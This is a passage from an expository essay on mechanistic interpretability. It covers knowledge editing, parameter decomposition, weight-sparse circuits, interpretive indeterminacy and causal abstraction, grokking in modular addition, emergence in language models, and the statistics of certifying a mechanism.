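In a second test, which avoids negation, the researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether the new statement was true or false. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, the model produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. The researchers had made 2,000 edits to each model, so some of this gap may be due to accumulated damage. Even so, if a model completes a sentence with "English" and then labels the completed sentence false, the edit has not simply replaced one stored fact with another.

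Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing methods such as ROME average under 50% on tests of these "ripple effects", although larger models do better.

Other work deals with the unintended side effects of edits. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) introduces a benchmark for side effects on neighbouring knowledge and an add-on that limits how far an edit spreads. The add-on made several editing methods more specific without making the edits less effective. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that applies 100 edits to one model in succession, in three different orders, to see whether side effects build up.

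An ideal edit that moved the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris would also change its country to France, but would leave the location of Pike Place Market unchanged. No choice of a few weights to edit guarantees this, because which changes should follow depends on what else is true. The Space Needle's location can be one item in a list of facts, but the model may not store it as a single item.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

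Tracing and editing start with parts that the network's designers chose, such as layers. Parameter decomposition instead tries to discover the parts in the weights, as a sparse autoencoder does in the activations. It treats all the weights as one long vector and splits that vector into a sum of components.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for dividing a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. In the paper's example, a network knows that the sky is blue. This knowledge might involve many neurons in several layers but still be a single vector in the space of weights. Removing that vector should affect only inputs that use the fact. The rose's share of the weights in the small memory was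 a component of this kind, although it involved all eight weights.

They tested the idea on toy networks where they knew what the parts should be. One network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so no function could have a neuron to itself. The method found a component for each function. Deleting half the components barely changed the output as long as the ones relevant to the input remained. The method also worked when the neurons were split between two layers, though more of the components then mixed two functions. Each function in these networks had a location in the space of weights, even though no single neuron was responsible for it.

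This first method needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust version that needs less computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a further version to a whole language model, though a very small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

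Each component is an outer product that reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another. A second network learns to predict which components are needed for each input. Another procedure searches the components predicted to be unnecessary for combinations whose removal would change the output, and training penalises any it finds.

Without this search, the method could reproduce the model's output perfectly by inventing a separate component for every text in the training data and labeling only that one necessary. The result would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. Requiring that the other components can be present or absent in any combination prevents this. Making up to eight times as many components available did not increase the number the method used, while comparable activation-based methods kept filling their dictionaries.

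The model needed about 10,000 components in all, and about 205 of them for each token. Some components work across the parts that designers built into the model. An attention layer, for example, consists of several "heads", each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own way, and researchers usually study heads one by one. In one layer, just one pair of components made several heads attend to recent tokens.

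### What the decomposition leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text by its loss, where lower is better. The original model's loss was 2.71, and all the components together gave 2.72. When they kept only the components that each input supposedly needed, the loss rose to about 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

The search for harmful combinations also shows that "unneeded" is a matter of degree. After 20 steps, it found combinations that changed the model's predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83). After 320 steps, the change was drastic (a divergence of 40.2). Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an extensive search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in parts that play no real role.

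Where a piece of knowledge appears to be located depends partly on how strict the test is. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Deleting one component lowers this probability to 0.158, deleting a different one instead lowers it to 0.243, and deleting both lowers it to 0.046. A set of 14 components is enough to produce the right answer if the researchers switch off everything else, but it fails when an adversary chooses which other components to leave on. For a slightly shorter version of the prompt, a set chosen to withstand such interference had 162 components.

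The researchers also edited one component by hand to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same effect and disturbed the rest of the model less. They admit they picked a favourable case. Their worked examples concern grammar, brackets and emoticons, so they have not yet shown that a fact like the Space Needle's location has its own component.

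The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce it by decomposing only what the network uses on chosen data and leaving the rest in one large component. They used this method to extract a smaller model from a four-layer one. The smaller model handles only CSS, the code that sets the style of web pages.

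### Training a network to keep things in one place

Another approach is to train networks in which knowledge is easier to locate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a network cannot easily spread a concept over many units.

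They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units and connections that could perform the task while every other unit stayed fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

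The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Early in the network, one unit becomes active for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The researchers found that their circuits were sufficient for the tasks, since the models still performed well with everything else frozen, and necessary, since deleting the circuits severely damaged performance.

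Gao and colleagues put a circuit for nested lists to a harder test by using it to predict a mistake that nobody had noticed. The model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (the numbers here are invented). Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. Among 20 tokens they give only 0.1, so it wrongly closes one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this mistake, and they did. Long lists also caused it in dense models of similar ability. Like the 35-user limit, the length at which the model fails is not stored anywhere, but the mechanism that produces it has a definite location in the network.

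For a model of a given size, sparser weights make it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, though the results are preliminary.

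Single weights can be meaningful in weight-sparse networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. In a dense model, the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, as the storage claim requires. The claim is therefore usually true of networks when nothing in their training discourages this sharing, but a network can have knowledge without it.

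## Is there one correct interpretation of a network, and at what level?

Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists predicted a mistake that nobody had noticed. This suggests that they had found how the network works, though another circuit in the same network might have predicted the same mistake. The general problem is interpretive indeterminacy, in which several incompatible readings of a system fit all the evidence equally well. It differs from the vagueness of a word like "tall" because each rival reading can be precise.

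The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the problem for human languages in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an untranslated language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and that translation can be adjusted to fit any of the three meanings. Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything that speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. Putnam's permutation argument, in which "tea" might refer to the Moon, later led to a similar conclusion about reference.

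Quine's linguist could only observe what people said and when. Researchers studying an artificial network have much more evidence, because they can read and change any activation.

### Two readings of two units

A made-up network shows how much the extra evidence helps. It computes XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its two hidden units are U, the sum of the inputs, and V, that sum minus 0.5, with negative results set to zero. The output is 3U − 4V.

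| Inputs | U | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

XOR means "at least one, and not both", so we naturally look for one unit that computes "or" and another that computes "and". If we treat U as on when it is at least 1, and V as on only when it is 1.5, then U computes "or" and V computes "and". But if we treat U as on only when it is 2, and V as on when it is at least 0.5, then U computes "and" and V computes "or". Both interpretations fit the activations for every input.

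We can tell the two readings apart by changing an activation. When one input is 1, U is 1 and V is 0.5. Suppose we then set U to 2, the value it has when both inputs are 1. If U is "or", it was already on, so the output should stay at 1. If U is "and", it has just switched on, so the output should become 0. The network outputs 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, so the "or" reading is right if we count anything above 0.5 as 1. That reading also passes this test for every other combination of the units' values.

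Tests like this, which copy an activation from one run into another, are central to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's states onto the algorithm's variables so that corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects. The algorithm can leave out details, such as whether U is 1 or 2, but it must correctly describe what causes what. This definition makes precise what it means to describe a network at a higher level.

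The algorithm's variables don't have to correspond to single units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) gives the example of a network that computes "and". One hidden unit is 0.94 × the first input − 0.34 × the second, and the other is 0.34 × the first input + 0.94 × the second, so each mixes both inputs. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

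Suppose we guess that the first hidden unit stands for the first input. We give the network the inputs 0 and 1, then set the first hidden unit to 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1. If the guess were right, the answer would now be "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". The hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes the two. If we rotate the pattern back, copy the first coordinate instead and rotate again, the answer is "true". Every other test of this kind also comes out right, so the network does implement the algorithm, but along directions that match neither unit.

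### 45,543 readings of one network

Testing the two readings of the XOR network by changing its activations ruled one out. To find out how many readings usually survive such tests, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check nearly every possible reading.

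They tried both of the usual ways to find a mechanism. One is to find a circuit that can do the task alone and then interpret its units. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they interpreted each unit as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that fitted its activations, or 45,543 in all.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and search for it in the network by copying activations. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR on this network, and both passed perfectly, at 159 different placements in total. Interventions are a stricter test than fitting activations, but they still did not identify a single algorithm or location.

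As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had only one circuit reading. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would make sense to reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra node.

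These are toy networks, and a network that has to do more may have fewer valid interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations fell as they went from one gate to four, then stopped falling significantly. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and nobody can count the interpretations of a language model this way.

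### An algorithm for every network

Méloux and colleagues allowed only simple mappings between activations and an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that does the task.

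The main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm. The result might follow because a flexible mapping can in effect recover the input from any layer, run the algorithm, and choose an activation pattern that leads to the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

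In one experiment, a language model is told that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should name the recipient, Juana. Sutter and colleagues used a complicated mapping to match an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained models, which had random weights and could not do the task.

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In another experiment, one of the three algorithms tested never rose much above 50%, apparently because the network that Sutter and colleagues used as a mapping was too small.

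Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made similar "triviality" arguments about physical objects. Searle suggested that if running a program requires only some mapping from physical states to the program's states, the wall behind him was running a word processor. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that the new theorem is stronger. Its mappings preserve causes and effects, a requirement that philosophers had hoped would block the earlier arguments.

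### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation pattern as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, without starting from a particular algorithm. If they always found the same features, those features would be good candidates for a network's real parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

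They first moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature made the rebuilt patterns more accurate, it held information the smaller dictionary had been missing, and if it made them less accurate, it duplicated information already there. They found many features of both kinds, and the first kind showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

They then trained another autoencoder on the directions of the larger dictionaries' features to test whether those features could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Training rewards sparsity, which favours combined features like this one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary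 with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. It represents the same information more sparsely, but it no longer shows that colour and shape are separate.

Leask and colleagues doubt that larger dictionaries will ever produce one correct list, and they recommend choosing the size that suits the task. Their result is less troubling than that of Méloux and colleagues. "A blue square" and "something blue and something square in the same place" are compatible descriptions, and we can translate between them, but two algorithms that compute XOR through different steps are conflicting accounts of what the network does.

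### Restricting the mappings

One response to the theorem is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations, which removes many of the absurd matches. In the task about Juana and Kristi, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, not in the untrained one.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows that the restriction is not enough. It describes a hypothetical unit added to a language model. The unit is active when the subject of a sentence is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can combine the two, so that copying the "feminine" value from another sentence changes "is" to "are". The model then seems to choose plural verbs for women, although the added unit has no effect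 on anything. This resembles the problem Makelov and colleagues described with the diagonal direction, but here both directions can have ordinary uses in the network.

They found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a one from the units to the tens. If the model does the same, copying "nothing to carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found one that often worked. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the mapping used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right. It hardly needed the "carry" variable that it had appeared to use. (Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

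The direction that separated sums needing a carry from other sums was also at right angles, in the mapping's space, to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions lined up for a feature that the model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Researchers can therefore check for parasite features by comparing these directions, but a high score on an intervention test does not rule them out.

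### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, but they deny that all of these algorithms explain what the network does. A good explanation also has to predict what the network will do in untested situations.

In their example, a child sees two pairs of pictures and has to decide whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical items or both contain different ones. A pair of identical shapes matches a pair of identical faces. If the child solves the task by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the two results, a child who can tell up from down should also succeed with arrows. An explanation that fits only the shapes and faces already tested makes no such prediction. The mappings behind the theorem are also likely to fail to predict new cases, since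 Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

There is some evidence that this works for language models. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that locating an algorithm's variables with linear mappings helped predict how well models would perform on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two others, and an altered version might give the prices in a different currency.

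Prediction also helps to explain how a network can be wrong. Suppose a network compares pairs of shapes correctly, except for one pair of different shapes that it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that interpretation the network makes no mistake. A simpler algorithm without the exception fits slightly worse, but it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair. If we always preferred the best fit, we could never say that a network was wrong, and many philosophers think that a state that can never be wrong does not represent anything.

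If two interpretations of a network make the same predictions for every input and every intervention, no experiment can distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. They suggest that anyone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

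### Deciding when two interpretations are the same

Some interpretations that seem to compete may be the same interpretation in different words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This allows them to test whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either one works.

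Researchers can test whether two networks work alike by making variants of each, changing only parts that do not matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activation patterns resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the two networks work alike, neither resemblance should be consistently stronger, and the score is near 1. If each network always resembles its own variants more, the score is 0.

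They calibrated the test on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits on a task like the one about Juana and Kristi. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

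The method could be useful if it shows that a large model works like a small one that researchers already understand. But it does not remove the indeterminacy. To use it, researchers have to know which parts do not matter, and Méloux and colleagues found that many different circuits can do the same job. Even when two networks work the same way, there can be several interpretations of how they work.

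Narrower questions can sometimes have one answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in a similar task. GPT-2 Small needs three of its 144 heads. In each of five models of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights, exactly one pair of heads was enough. With a stricter success threshold of 95%, some of the five need three heads, so the answer depends on the threshold. But once researchers fix the task, the type of part and the threshold, the network determines the answer.

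### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-understood case of a sudden change in a network is that of a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a clock with 113 numbers.

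The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had never seen. Little seemed to change for thousands more rounds of training, but after around 10,000 rounds, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network places each number on several circles. On one of them, going up by 1 moves 14/113 of the way round, and on the others it moves 35, 41, 42 or 52 parts in 113. To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their angles with standard identities such as

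cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Then, for every possible answer *c*, it calculates the cosine of the angle between *a* + *b* and *c* on each circle, and adds up the results. The cosine of zero is 1, so the right answer gets the highest total.

Several circles work better than one. With a single circle on which consecutive numbers sit 1/113 of a turn apart, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. With the network's five circles weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

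When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies made it slightly better. Five cosine terms also accounted for 95% of the variance in its outputs, more than 1.4 million numbers across all the sums.

The algorithm also explains the jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. Both measures changed steadily long before the jump. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the circles alongside the memorised answers. Training also constantly pushed the weights to shrink, which eventually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rose only during this last phase, when the circles were already in place.

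The network's ability to add is weakly emergent in the broad sense, since no single weight can add but the ability follows from the weights together. It may not be emergent by Bedau's narrower definition, because the circles explain the network's answers without a step-by-step simulation.

Whether two networks add in the same way depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that different training settings lead to different circuits for modular addition, and proposes a single abstract algorithm that all of these circuits may implement.

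A network can also look unreadable because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they become readable when each number is written as a power of a fixed number. On a clock with 7 numbers, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. In these terms, the network uses only a few frequencies and multiplies numbers by adding their exponents.

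### Emergent abilities in language models

Claims about sudden abilities in language models usually concern the size of the model, not the length of training. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are absent in small models, present in large ones, and impossible to predict from the smaller models' results. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

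Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. An answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If an answer has three digits, each with the same independent chance of being right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to chances of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Whole-answer accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and 19 between the two larger ones. Per-digit accuracy rises by about 19 points and then 13, so the acceleration disappears.

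Krakauer and colleagues report that other studies question whether this explanation covers every case. A user who needs correct sums also has good reason to care about whole answers. The two sides may both be right about the grokking network, because its accuracy jumped while its mechanism developed gradually.

For Krakauer and colleagues, neither a jump nor its absence settles whether something is emergent. They require that a system have a new and simpler description that still predicts what it does, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. They look for at least some of five signs:

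- a new internal organisation appears as the system grows
- the system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes
- the system uses compressed internal representations
- it develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- what it learns from one task helps with others.

They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In a quartz crystal, simple atoms that all follow the same rules produce electrical properties that nobody designed, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system because training adjusts every weight using a huge amount of human text, so complex behavior is less surprising. For knowledge-in systems, they want researchers to identify both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it, which a graph of test scores cannot show.

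The modular addition network meets this standard fairly well. Its circles provide a new alphabet for describing it, five frequencies replace a very large number of weights, and Nanda and colleagues showed how the weights produce the circles. Nobody has an account this complete of how a large language model does arithmetic, let alone of how it represents a concept like "chimpanzee".

### Starting from the whole or from the parts

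Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should study AI systems from the top down, as they study other complex systems. Researchers would start with large-scale patterns in what a model does and represents instead of trying to explain it from its smallest parts. The success of fluid dynamics supports this approach, as does the simple classifier that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests.

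Defenders of mechanistic work reply that behaviour can hide what matters, so researchers have to examine the parts. An exact example comes from He and colleagues, who describe two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities after a set delay. Tests that set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, however many are run. If researchers also record one internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1.

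The same paper sets out when an experiment can certify a claim about a mechanism, meaning that it limits the chance of wrongly asserting the claim whatever the truth is. What matters is how much each trial tells us, on average, about the difference between the actual mechanism and the most similar one that would make the claim false. If this amount is *D* and the acceptable chance of error is *α*, the average number of trials must be at least

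ln(1/*α*) / *D*

For a 5% chance of error, ln(1/*α*) is about 3, so if *D* is 0.01, researchers need at least 300 trials. If *D* is zero, as with the two networks above, they cannot certify the claim without a different kind of experiment.

Behavioural tests can estimate how often a model fails on a particular kind of input. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answers, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of that kind would do so. But the model may still give a harmful answer to a request with a rare trigger phrase that was not in the sample.

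Top-down methods that look inside a model, for instance by finding a direction associated with deception, can show how often that direction identifies known examples, but not whether the model uses the direction when it deceives. *Parasite Features* warns that a direction found this way might also steer some unrelated output.

Mechanistic methods can certify that a particular mechanism exists. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of them, along with a mechanism for refusing requests. They had predicted how many interventions each test would need, and 89% of the tests fell within the predicted range. Claims close to a threshold need more interventions, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gap. If a claim requires a set of heads to succeed 90% of the time, certifying a set that succeeds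 92% of the time takes about four times as many interventions as certifying one that succeeds 94% of the time.

Safety often depends on the claim that no part of a model does something dangerous. Showing this means ruling out every candidate, whereas one working example is enough to show that a mechanism exists. He and colleagues had to rule out 10,440 possibilities to show that no single head or pair of heads was enough in GPT-2 Small. Sets of ten heads would give about 770 trillion possibilities, and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. Even a complete search would cover only the chosen type of part and the inputs tested, so it could miss a mechanism that a rare phrase activates.
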